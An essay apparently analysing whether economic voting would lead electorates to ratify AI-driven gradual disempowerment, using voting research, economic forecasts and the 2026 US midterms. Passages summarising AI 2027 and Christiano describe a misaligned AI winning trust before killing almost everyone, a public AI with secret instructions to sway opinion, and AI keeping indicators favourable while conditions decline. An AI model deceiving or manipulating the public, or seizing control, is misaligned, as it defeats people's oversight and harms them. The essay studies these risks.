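# Would voters reward an AI boom that leaves people with less influence? The evidence from economic voting

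## Economic voting, and what an AI boom without human influence would look like

Economic voting means voting for or against incumbents, the people or party in office, according to how the economy has done. Political scientists have measured it systematically since the early 1970s. Their basic finding is that governments tend to gain votes when the economy does well and lose them when it does badly.

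Some AI researchers describe a future in which AI systems take over much of the work. GDP rises, goods get cheaper and share prices climb, but people in general lose influence, meaning their power to steer the economy and the state through work, spending, taxes, votes and the ability to refuse cooperation. Voters who reward growth might re-elect the governments that preside over all this. The loss of influence would then continue with electoral approval, although nobody had put the loss itself to a vote.

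Whether that is likely depends a good deal on what voters are responding to when they respond to "the economy".

### What voters judge, and how researchers measure it

Most of the research assumes retrospective voting, in which people judge incumbents by past results rather than by what candidates promise. Voters can tell whether the last few years went well or badly without reading a manifesto or understanding monetary policy. But they can learn little from good results about what caused them or what people gave up for them.

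Voters can judge past results by their own finances, which is called pocketbook voting, or by the state of the national economy, which is called sociotropic voting. A translator who loses her job to software in a year when the country is booming will turn against the government if she votes her pocketbook, but may well support it if she votes sociotropically.

Researchers usually put the relationship into an equation of this form:

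*incumbent vote share = constant + coefficient × economic change + other factors*

The constant is the share of the vote the incumbents would get if the economy stood still and everything else were neutral. Economic change is whatever measure the researcher picks, often the growth of income per head in the year before the election. The coefficient is how many percentage points of the vote each extra point of growth adds. With an invented constant of 48 and coefficient of 1.5, growth of 2 percent yields 51 percent of the vote and a contraction of 1 percent yields 46.5 percent. The other factors include wars, scandals and party loyalties (models of US presidential approval have had separate terms for Vietnam and Watergate), plus a remainder for everything the researcher did not measure.

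This standard equation has no term for human influence. If voters minded losing influence, the effect would appear among the other factors as a penalty on incumbents. The question about an AI boom is whether that penalty would exist and, if so, whether it would exceed the coefficient times the growth.

Kramer (1971), in *Short-Term Fluctuations in U.S. Voting Behavior, 1896–1964*, fitted models of this type to almost seven decades of votes for the US House of Representatives. Kramer assumed only that voters ask whether an administration's performance has been satisfactory by some simple standard. Growth in real income per head was the main economic influence on the vote. The models as a whole, which also allow for presidential coattails and long-run partisan trends, account for close to two-thirds of the variation in the vote. *Fluctuations in U.S. Voting Behavior*, a 1985 paper from the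 Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, puts the part due to the economy at about half. Kiewiet and Udell, in *Twenty-five Years after Kramer*, re-estimated the models with improved figures for the years before the Second World War and found that the effect of income hardly depended on which series they used.

A share of variation measures how closely votes follow the economy. Estimating how many votes a boom would win requires the coefficient, which differs from place to place. Benton estimated in 2005 that in Latin America the incumbent party loses 1.7 points of the vote when GDP per head drops by one percentage point, which is enough to decide only a close race.

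National totals cannot show whether people vote on their own finances or on the country's, because both tend to get worse together in a recession. Kinder and Kiewiet (1981), in *Sociotropic Politics*, used surveys of individual American voters from the 1972, 1974 and 1976 elections to separate the two. Votes were related to judgements of the national economy but mostly not to personal hardship. Among people who voted in the 1974 congressional election but not the 1972 one, personal economic misfortune was unrelated to vote choice. Voters whose own economic situation had worsened since the last election shifted only very slightly to the opposition. Personal experience of unemployment did seem to affect presidential votes, but after Kinder and Kiewiet controlled for age, race, sex and socio-economic status, the effect remained only for 1972. Hardship did not drive people to vote in protest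 either, and if anything it slightly lowered turnout.

These surveys are American and cover one decade, though later work on European voters also finds that views of the national economy matter. In the AI scenario, a government could keep the votes of people who had lost their jobs if they thought the country was thriving. But sociotropic voters may count mass job loss as part of how the country is doing, and so decide that it is not thriving.

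How strong the effect is varies a lot, and for a long time researchers could not agree even on the average. Duch and Stevenson (2005), in *Context and the Economic Vote*, list the conflicting results. Lewis-Beck and Mitchell found an economic vote in 27 elections. Powell and Whitten, with about 100, found one whose size depends on how clearly voters can see who is responsible for policy. Paldam, with 197, found at best a very weak effect. Duch and Stevenson's remedy was to model individual voters instead of national totals and to let the coefficient differ from survey to survey:

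*log-odds of voting for the chief executive's party = b₀ + b₁ × the voter's view of the past economy + the voter's other characteristics*

Log-odds rescale probability so that the predicted chance stays between 0 and 100 percent. Each survey gets its own b₀ and b₁, so that a strong economic vote in one election does not hide a weak one in another. Duch and Stevenson extended the project in their 2008 book, *The Economic Vote*, which uses 165 election studies from 19 countries over 20 years. They conclude that economic voting exists and that its size differs significantly between political settings, partly because voters give the economy less weight where they think the incumbents had little influence on it.

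The strength of the effect seems to vary more between settings than between decades. *A Changing Economic Vote in Western Europe?* concentrates on seven countries, including Britain, Germany and Italy, and finds that the economic vote was stable over time. There were good reasons to expect change, since weaker party loyalties should have strengthened the economic vote and globalisation should have weakened it.

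### A boom in which people matter less

The scenario comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). In it, AI becomes the cheaper and better option in one role after another, firms and governments that don't adopt it fall behind those that do, and humans gradually lose influence through ordinary competition. This doesn't require a sudden event, such as a system escaping control and seizing power, which is the subject of much writing on AI catastrophe.

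Their argument about the economy starts from the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work. In the United States it has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of GDP. Because people get most of their money by working and firms get most of their revenue by selling to people, the economy produces roughly what people want without anyone having to direct it.

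Workers whose labor is needed can also strike, avoid employers they disapprove of, or boycott a company with money they earned elsewhere. An industry that does social harm has to persuade people to work in it, unless it runs on AI. Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning to governments, which depend on citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. They think this dependence does more than voting or deliberate consumer choice to keep institutions in line with what people want. It is hard to notice because every society so far has had it.

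If AI replaces most human labour, one of two possible outcomes is relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off in absolute terms while their share of influence shrinks. Labour's share of income falls gradually towards zero, but households still receive money from stocks they own, government transfers or a universal basic income. Eventually almost all economic activity might serve AI operations, such as building computing infrastructure for purposes that no human chose or could understand.

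In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing more expensive even as total output grows. Markets might stop maintaining the supply chains that only humans need. Some things, such as entertainment, could remain plentiful.

The theory of economic voting is easy to apply to absolute disempowerment. People who cannot afford necessities have both pocketbook and sociotropic reasons to vote the government out, if elections still function by then. The theory is harder to apply to relative disempowerment, because the government has done well by the usual standards.

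This is why Kulveit and colleagues expect growth to mask the shift. GDP counts output regardless of who or what produces it and for whom, so a data centre that serves other AI systems adds to it just as a hospital does. Household purchasing power may be rising too. The public sector could look equally healthy, with less crime and petty corruption, higher revenue, more efficient services and elections still taking place. Retrospective voters would find little to complain about on these measures.

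Timing could make the problem worse. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise in the early phase of automation and collapse before automation is complete, so any election in the early phase would take place while pay was rising. They therefore want to track three other measures alongside the labour share: the share of GDP attributable to AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount of AI spending that no human supervises. None of these gets as much election coverage as growth and unemployment.

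The inference from a falling labour share to a loss of influence can be challenged. People who live on dividends or transfers still spend money, and their spending still affects what firms make. If capital were owned widely enough, the labour share could in principle fall very far without consumers losing that influence. Kulveit and colleagues answer that transfers would leave people dependent on the state, and that AI systems would come to command a growing share of resources themselves. The second claim is speculative, but their answer depends heavily on it, because if most output still went to households, people would lose influence as workers but much less as consumers.

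Estimates of the economic voting coefficient come from economies where the labour share was steady, so earnings grew along with output. Past elections therefore cannot easily show whether voters were rewarding output or pay. This makes the estimates hard to apply to the scenario, in which output and pay no longer rise together.

### How far the forecasts are from the scenario

Few economists expect anything close to this, and certainly not soon. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), 32 forecasters predicted US growth of 2.1 to 2.4 percent a year from 2026 to 2029, with unemployment of 4.2 to 4.3 percent. According to Chinn's *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (2026), forecasters in the next edition expected continued growth and gave contraction a low probability.

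AI has so far affected investment much more clearly than work. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper with most of its analysis from June, documents a steep rise in data-centre spending but only small effects on jobs and productivity. The World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists' Outlook* (2026) names AI as the leading source of optimism, but describes real incomes as stagnant or falling across most regions. Those incomes matter for a politician hoping to campaign on AI, since Kramer's main variable was real income per head.

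Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed long-run forecasts in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the US public. Respondents gave their overall forecasts, and then forecasts assuming "rapid" AI progress, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In this scenario, AI outperforms all freelance software engineers and paralegals, compresses years of research into months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. The definition does not specify how quickly firms adopt AI.

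| Median forecast for the US | Annual growth 2045–49, overall | Annual growth 2045–49, rapid AI | Labour force participation 2050, overall | Labour force participation 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, is now about 62 percent. The economists' forecast of 55 percent under rapid progress would be a large drop. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of it, around 10 million jobs, to AI and the rest mostly to an ageing population. The economists also expect the richest tenth of households to hold 80 percent of wealth by then, up from 71 percent in 2023. Even with participation at 55 percent, more than half of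 adults would be in the workforce. Participation also differs from the labour share, because people can keep their jobs while their pay grows more slowly than the rest of the economy.

The forecast growth would also have a modest effect on votes. The economists forecast that rapid AI would add one percentage point to annual growth, and the AI experts forecast 2.3. At Benton's rate of 1.7 points of the vote per point of growth, this would add less than two points to an incumbent's vote under the economists' forecast and about four under the AI experts'. This calculation is crude, because it uses a coefficient from Latin America and doesn't allow for voters getting used to faster growth. But it suggests that the boom in the central forecasts would help incumbents without making them unbeatable.

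Economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14 percent chance. They made that estimate before most of the AI progress of 2026 and might give a higher one now. They were also much less certain about its effects. Their combined forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress give a roughly one in seven chance that participation drops below 45 percent, and the upper end of their range for growth is 8.4 percent a year.

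Other published estimates vary even more. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate by Acemoglu that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a model by Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute. Korinek's economy is close to the one Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. Much of this variation comes from different assumptions, not different theories. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's estimate with a much higher one that Aghion and Bunel got from the same formula with different inputs.

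Budget economists have begun to work through a milder version of the scenario. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) sets out four possible paths for the next 30 years, without assigning odds to them. In the most severe, productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than the Congressional Budget Office projects, the number of workers falls by 6 percent, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. An extra point of growth for 30 years makes GDP about 35 percent larger. If none of that reached workers, a labour share of 60 percent would fall to around 45 percent, which is far outside the historical range for the United States but still well above zero. The Congressional Budget Office itself projects that AI will add only 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity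 growth over the coming decade.

The mood is similar outside the United States. The *Financial Times* polled 94 economists in Asia, the US and Europe in October 2026, and 54 percent expected AI to bring significant gains in growth and productivity to many or nearly all G20 economies within ten years. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026), an account of the poll on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that most did not expect lasting mass unemployment.

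The scenario of Kulveit and colleagues is therefore at the extreme end of expert opinion, and faster AI progress alone would not necessarily make it a typical view. Karger and colleagues found that their experts' disagreement about the long run was mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive.

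## The view that prosperity would win the votes

If AI brought growth on the scale that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, the simplest prediction from economic voting is that the governments in office would win re-election. Voters would then have ratified the loss of human influence, even if they did not want it, because they liked the results enough to vote for more of the same.

This argument usually appears as part of a larger story about AI. The most detailed version is in *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a month-by-month scenario that splits into two endings in late 2027. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, so they had to decide how voters would react. The result is a chain of informed guesses, not evidence about voters.

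### Two endings with the same economy

In both endings a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds superhuman AI in a race with China. In the "race" ending it continues with a system whose goals differ from those of its makers. By the holidays of 2027 GDP is "ballooning" and politics has become friendlier, but Kokotajlo and colleagues remark that this was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. People who had warned of disaster are mocked because nothing has gone wrong. By late 2029 most people either pretend to do their jobs or live on a luxurious basic income, and they trust the AI more with every week that passes without treachery, until it kills almost everyone in 2030.

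The race ending depicts the public approving of a loss of control, but it includes no vote that could ratify that loss. It never describes a US presidential election, though one is due in November 2028.

The "slowdown" ending does have an election. The committee that oversees OpenBrain votes 6–4 to slow down, and the company replaces the untrustworthy system with one that follows orders. The vice president is the incumbent party's candidate. In February 2028 OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion, but people see job losses accelerating. By March most voters want AI to stop, and the vice president is trailing badly. He campaigns on having stopped OpenBrain from creating dangerous superintelligence rather than on the administration's record of pushing AI forward.

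In May the president announces that superhuman AI exists, and the public gets a smaller version with secret instructions to improve public opinion of AI. In July the United States and China agree to a treaty that ends their arms race, and the vice president's polls rise sharply. By September he leads by five points. When people at town halls ask who controls the AIs, he mentions a committee of security experts and technocrats without giving details. His opponent wants Congress to be in charge, but the vice president replies that it would be too slow, which satisfies most of the public. GDP growth is "stratospheric" by October, and he wins easily in November.

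The order of events doesn't fit economic voting very well, although the result looks like it. The vice president was ahead before the chapter in which growth takes off. The treaty turned the polls, helped by the administration's decision to release more information. Both would count among the "other factors" in the standard equation. Growth may have turned a five-point lead into an easy win, but Kokotajlo and colleagues don't separate its effect from that of the other factors. Voters in their scenario were also ready to punish the incumbents while OpenBrain's value was soaring, and supported them only after the fear of war had gone.

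Comparing the two endings supports the view better. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the economy of 2028 in almost the same words in both. People lose their jobs, but AI systems in government manage the change so well that people are happy to be replaced. Tax revenue grows as fast as output, and politicians become unusually generous to people who have lost out. One ending leads to extinction, while in the other a tiny circle of people controls the AIs, although Kokotajlo and colleagues think most people end up much better off than they expected in 2025. A retrospective voter who looked only at economic results would have the same reasons to re-elect the government in either ending.

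### Prosperity that is easier to measure than control

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gives a more general reason to expect this. Machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure over short periods. If an AI system has to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, it can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Christiano draws the same contrast between increasing someone's wealth on paper and increasing their effective control over resources. In relative disempowerment, people's wealth on paper increases but their effective control over resources does not.

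Christiano expects that people really will get richer for a while. Educated people stay divided over whether things are going well, partly because the forces taking control away from humans look a lot like familiar problems such as corporate lobbying. Some states may try to slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily. The whole system is also working towards measurable goals that include the appearance of prosperity, so the indicators voters use might stay good after the conditions behind them have worsened.

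But in Christiano's scenario, many voters have a vague sense that something has gone wrong, and there may be large populist movements for reform, though these mostly aim at the wrong things. Voters could remove incumbents without changing the course, and so lose influence without having endorsed the loss at the polls.

### Four conditions

The argument that prosperity would lead voters to ratify the loss needs four things to be true:

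1. Voters notice the prosperity and value it.
2. They credit the incumbents with it.
3. They give the loss of influence less weight than the prosperity.
4. The result then entrenches the course, so that later voters find it harder to reverse.

A boom can appear in the statistics while few people feel it. Even if everybody feels it, voters may not credit the incumbent. In *AI 2027*, the oversight committee gives the opposition candidate the same AI advice as the president, so he can propose the same popular policies and try to deny the president credit for them.

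*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) provides some experimental evidence on the third condition. Participants read about government tasks that officials handled either alone or with help from AI. Those who learned of AI's practical benefits in routine work trusted the government more than those who read only about human officials (by 0.36 on a standardised scale), but felt less in control (by 0.25). So people can sense that they are losing control and still think better of the government that is taking it from them, as the third condition requires.

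However, the gain in trust depended on how AI in government was described, and three other descriptions lowered trust below the level for human officials. One of them stressed dependency on AI, and 81.6 percent of the people who read it felt a lack of control, compared with 45.4 percent of those who read only about humans. An opposition party could presumably draw attention to that dependency too. But the experiment measured trust and feelings of control, and people may feel uneasy about AI in government without changing their vote.

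*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a mechanism for the fourth condition. Governments attend to visible crises and neglect slow structural risks. Each crisis takes money and analysts away from long-term work, and human deliberation starts to look slow and expensive next to AI, so governments delegate more. People then lose the expertise they would need to challenge the decisions. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, and standard safeguards, such as procedures for contesting decisions, only delay this to between 25 and 35 years. The simulations concern a future that nobody can observe yet, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and shouldn't be used to predict its timing.

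Sahoo's argument also suggests how a government might survive mass job losses. Unemployment is visible, so it attracts emergency relief, while the slower decline in people's economic role gets little attention. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, both parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses their job. This promise addresses the economic grievance but not the question of control.

If the fourth condition fails, ratification is much less serious. Voters might re-elect a government because of a boom, regret it, and vote for a different course four years later.

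### A worked example

An invented formula shows how growth and the loss of influence could offset each other:

*incumbent vote = 50 + 1 × (growth − 2) − 1 × p × d*

Growth is in percent a year, and voters consider 2 percent normal. The variable *d* is the size of the loss of influence, scaled so that each point would lower the incumbents' vote share by one percentage point if voters perceived the whole loss. The variable *p* is the share of the loss that voters perceive, from 0 to 1. All the numbers are illustrative.

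Suppose growth is 6 percent and *d* is 5. The boom then adds four points to the incumbents' vote share. If voters perceive a fifth of the loss, it subtracts one point and the incumbents win with 53 percent. If voters perceive nine-tenths of it, it subtracts 4.5 points and the incumbents lose with 49.5 percent. At *p* = 0.8, the perceived loss cancels the four-point gain and the incumbents get 50 percent.

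| Incumbent vote when *d* = 5 | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 3.5% | 50.5% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| Growth of 6% | 53.0% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| Growth of 8% | 55.0% | 53.5% | 51.5% |

The 3.5 percent in the first row is the economists' median forecast under rapid AI progress in the survey by Karger and colleagues. At that rate, the break-even point drops to 0.3, so the incumbents win only if voters miss most of the loss. At rates above 7 percent, they win even if voters notice all of it. The argument for ratification is therefore much stronger for an explosive boom than for the one most economists expect.

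How much credit voters give the government matters just as much. If they attribute only half of the extra growth to it, the government gains two points instead of four from growth of 6 percent, and the break-even point falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

The incumbents' position also worsens over time unless something else changes. Suppose that the loss of influence doubles to 10 by the next election and growth stays at 6 percent. The boom still earns four points, so the government now loses if voters perceive more than 0.4 of the loss. A steady boom cannot outweigh a growing loss forever if voters judge the whole loss. Incumbents would stay safe if voters came to notice less of it, or if they came to regard earlier losses as normal and judged only the latest one. Either is possible, but the argument holds only if one of them happens or if the first few victories are enough to make the course irreversible.

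### Why politicians would go along with it

The formula ignores that politicians would adjust their behaviour to whatever wins votes. A well-known economic model of this kind of adjustment comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which studied agents who have several tasks when the principal, the person they work for, can measure only some of the results. One of its examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills that appear in tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

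In the simplest version an agent divides effort between a task with a measurable result and a task without one. Pay consists of a fixed sum plus an amount α for each unit of the measured result. When the tasks compete for the agent's effort, a higher α draws effort away from the unmeasured task. The principal cannot reward that task directly, and can encourage it only by lowering α. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best rate:

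*α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + r × σ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))*

B₁ and B₂ are what the principal gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, respectively. C₁₂ describes how much harder one task becomes when the agent does more of the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes harder as the agent does more of it. The denominator accounts for risk, where *r* is the agent's risk aversion and σ² represents the measurement error. If the measurement is perfect, the denominator equals 1.

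Suppose growth is the measured task and preserving human influence is the unmeasured one. Suppose also that voters can measure growth perfectly, and take invented values of 3 for B₁ (the value of growth to voters), 4 for B₂ (the value of influence) and 0.5 for C₁₂/C₂₂. If voters cared only about growth, the best reward for it would be 3. Because they also care about influence, the best reward is 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1. If influence were worth 6 to them, the best reward would be zero. People who vote on the economy alone don't make this deduction, so they give politicians a stronger incentive to pursue growth than is good for the voters themselves.

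Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result, using the example of a building contractor. Suppose the unmeasured part of the job is essential, so that the rest is worthless without it, and the contractor can shift effort freely between the two. The client should then pay a flat fee with no bonus, because any bonus would lead the contractor to put all the effort into the part that earns it. If human influence were essential in this sense, voters would do best not to reward growth at all.

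When work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the result reverses, so the principal should reward the measured task more. This may describe most of modern history. A government that needed people as workers and taxpayers could raise growth by educating them and keeping them healthy, which also made them harder to ignore. Rewarding growth would have been a sensible rule for voters, even if they never thought about influence. If AI makes growth depend on data centres instead of people, the same rule could start to harm them.

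An electorate differs from an employer in that millions of voters cannot agree on a rate of reward, and no single voter can change it. Politicians may also care about democracy for its own sake, just as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers will teach some higher-order thinking without a bonus for it. Such motives would limit the neglect, but the rising electoral reward for economic growth would work against them.

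The model also implies remedies that don't depend on voters changing their habits. An employer can assign the hard-to-measure tasks to a separate person who earns no bonus for the others, or can restrict what employees may do. The political equivalents would be an independent body that protects human influence, or constitutional limits on what governments may delegate to AI. Sahoo proposes similar measures, including protected budgets for long-term institutions and a requirement that people deliberate on important decisions themselves. However, elected politicians would probably have to introduce these measures, and would give up some growth by doing so.

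### What re-election would endorse

Suppose that all of this happened and the incumbents won. It would still be unclear whether voters had consented to losing influence.

Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, defines one person as accountable to another if they are obliged to act on the other's behalf and the other can reward or punish them for how they do it. Elected politicians meet this definition, but it doesn't specify what they are accountable for, a question Fearon finds more interesting than the definition.

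Fearon distinguishes between using elections to sanction poor performance and using them to select good politicians. Voters who sanction ask whether the last term was good enough, while voters who select ask which candidate is likely to do better in the next one. In the slowdown ending, the first kind of voter might re-elect the governing party because it averted a war, and the second might support the vice president because he seems more competent than his opponent. Neither has to approve of the committee that controls the AIs. The vice president's campaign didn't ask them to, since he was running on his record of keeping dangerous superintelligence from being built.

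Each voter also has only one vote to express a view on many issues. Imagine that 60 of 100 voters want Congress to control the AIs and 40 are happy with the committee. All 40 vote for the vice president. So do 20 of the 60, because they care more about keeping the treaty with China. He wins 60 to 40, even though 60 voters disagree with him about who should control AI. The problem is worse if both parties would continue the same course, because then no combination of votes could reject it.

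Even if influence were the only issue besides growth, no one could tell from the result why voters had put up with the loss. In the worked example, the incumbents get 52 percent whether voters perceive 0.4 of the loss and give it full weight or perceive 0.8 of it and give it half weight. Only the second case looks like consent, because in the first the voters didn't see most of what they were giving up. The slowdown election is closer to the first case. People asked who controlled the AIs, but the vice president withheld the details, while an AI system with secret instructions worked to improve the public's opinion of AI.

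Voters who understood that AI was taking over decisions could still have good reasons to approve. *Gradual Disempowerment* tends to treat handing decisions to AI as a loss. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) objects that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that AI that reliably pursued the right goals could make better decisions and even increase people's effective control over their situation. It concludes that refusing to hand decisions over could be a grave mistake. On this view, re-electing a government that gives AI more authority might be a sound judgement.

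The objection depends on the AI having the right goals, and voters could not tell that from the economy. In *AI 2027*, the boom looks the same whether the AI is obedient or preparing to kill everyone. Voters would need to know what the systems are trying to do, who can give them orders, and whether a later electorate could take back the systems' authority before they could give informed consent. If later voters could not take it back, a single election would also bind people who had no vote in it.

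## The view that voters would not be satisfied by such a boom

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, American voters took both houses of Congress away from the party that had promoted the AI boom. The economy was growing, share prices were up and unemployment was low. This is the best evidence so far for doubting that prosperity would protect incumbents.

People can dislike a boom for different reasons. Some don't feel any richer, because prices have risen or the gains have gone to other people. Others may feel the benefits but still object to having less say. Both groups might vote against the government, but a successor who won by promising lower prices would have no mandate to restore people's influence.

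### The economy on election day

Five days before the vote, the Commerce Department estimated that GDP had grown at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter, up from 2.2 percent in the second. (An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year.) Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that this was the fastest growth in a year. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4 percent, and consumer spending at 3.8 percent. President Trump told reporters that the country was "doing unbelievably well".

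On 25 November the Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), revised third-quarter growth up to 4.3 percent, too late for any voter to take it into account. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to the AI buildout, software and consumer spending. But Brown also reports a growth rate of only 0.2 percent for the last quarter of 2025, so voters who looked back over a full year saw weaker growth than the third-quarter figure suggests.

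The other familiar indicators were mostly good. According to the Associated Press analysis *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (2026), the S&P 500 was up more than 10 percent since January and unemployment stood at 4.2 percent. But annual consumer price inflation was 3.7 percent, up from 3 percent when Trump's second term began.

The Associated Press names the construction of AI infrastructure as the major driver of growth, but whether it is depends on how one treats imports. GDP counts only domestic production, so when a firm buys a foreign server for $1 million, statisticians add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million for imports. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that the two entries were about equal in the third quarter, so most of the direct contribution cancels out.

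In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate the economy without the data centre buildout. Spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Roughly half of that is above the earlier trend, and Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imports. In the simulation, the buildout alone had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Including the stock market boom that came with it brings the total to 0.6 percent and lowers the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

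These are total gains since mid-2024, not yearly growth rates. They come from a single model and leave out any productivity gains from using AI, which Furman thinks are small so far. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has a much higher estimate, which EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports as a contribution to recent growth. Imports probably explain a good part of the gap, because the extra spending in Furman's estimate also comes to 1.3 percent of GDP before subtracting imports.

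The boom also had costs for people who didn't own shares. Furman argues that extra demand in an economy already at full employment pushes up interest rates, which hurts housing. Home building shrank at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter, which Rainey blames on data centres. Spending on factory construction fell by 22 percent over the past year. Carollo and colleagues found that the prices of some inputs to data centres, such as memory chips, have also risen. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's release. A family hoping for an affordable mortgage could reasonably have thought that the boom was making things worse.

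### A heavy defeat

Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, a gain of 44, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. It is their largest House majority since 1992 (ABC News, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*, 2026). By early December they had 259 House seats, with three races undecided, and led the national House vote by 14.2 percentage points (Beeton, *Elections Have Consequences*, 2026). They also won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932 (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026).

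The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 100,000 midterm voters across all 50 states. Most of the answers below come from the Associated Press analysis, and the two on the country's most important issue come from PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

| Answer | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| The cost of living was a crucial or major factor in their vote | about 9 in 10 |
| The economy favours the wealthy | about 7 in 10 |
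| Trump's own policies fuelled inflation | about two-thirds |
| AI will do more to hurt society | about 6 in 10 |
| The economy is the most important issue | about 4 in 10 |
| The state of democracy is the most important issue | about 3 in 10 |
| AI was a crucial factor in their vote | about one-quarter |

The argument that prosperity wins votes depends on people noticing the prosperity and crediting the government with it, but in 2026 most voters did neither. Three-quarters described the economy as not good or poor, according to ABC News' *Voter frustration about the economy went beyond gas prices* (2026), and most thought that Trump's policies had stifled growth.

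Voters did notice prices. Prices were still rising, though more slowly, when Trump told a rally in Iowa that they were "coming way down". The Bureau of Economic Analysis's index of consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 2.1 percent in the third quarter. By Brown's figures, it was still 3.6 percent higher in September than a year before.

In national exit polls by CBS News (2026), people who called the economy bad voted for Democrats over Republicans, and so did people who were worse off than two years earlier or who found inflation a hardship. Party loyalty may have shaped some of these answers, since supporters of the opposition tend to take a gloomier view of the economy whatever its condition.

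The figure of nine in ten is less informative than it looks, because a group that includes nearly all voters will vote much like the whole electorate. About six in ten of those voters backed Democrats, but a 14-point lead means that Democrats won about 57 percent of the overall vote. The two-thirds who blamed Trump's policies for inflation are better evidence that prices hurt the government, because only about half of voters blamed Joe Biden's in the 2022 midterms, when inflation was considerably higher.

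Voters' complaint about the rich also went beyond envy among people with low incomes. In California, a majority of voters with household incomes of $300,000 or more thought the economy was tilted towards the wealthy. Yet a slight majority of voters nationally had a favourable view of capitalism, and only about a third favoured socialism. Many people evidently objected to how the gains were shared but not to the market economy that produced them.

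### How much AI had to do with it

The president's party usually loses midterms. Before 2026, it had gained House seats in only two midterms since the Second World War, in 1998 and 2002. In 2018, during Trump's first term, Democrats gained 40 seats and led the national vote by nearly nine points, although unemployment was below 4 percent and inflation was about 2.5 percent. If Trump's party would trail by that much in any midterm held in a good economy, other factors account for only five or six points of the Democrats' lead in 2026. A single earlier election is a poor baseline, but the comparison shows that attributing the whole defeat to the economy, let alone to AI, would be misleading.

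Several other factors could explain those remaining points. Voters from California to Mississippi broadly agreed that Trump's tariffs had done more harm than good. Energy costs jumped after the war with Iran began in February. ABC News also cites concern about corruption, and PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes most voters as exhausted by Trump after more than a decade. All of this happened during the same two years as the AI buildout, so a national vote total cannot separate their effects.

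The boom was also too small to show what a very large one would do. Benton estimated that each point of growth in Latin America was worth 1.7 points of the vote. At that rate, Slok's 1.3 points of growth would have gained the Republicans about two points of the vote. Furman's 0.6 percent would have gained them about one, even if voters had credited them with all of it in a single year. The Republicans lost by 14 points, so neither gain would have saved them, though growth of 8 or 10 percent a year might have.

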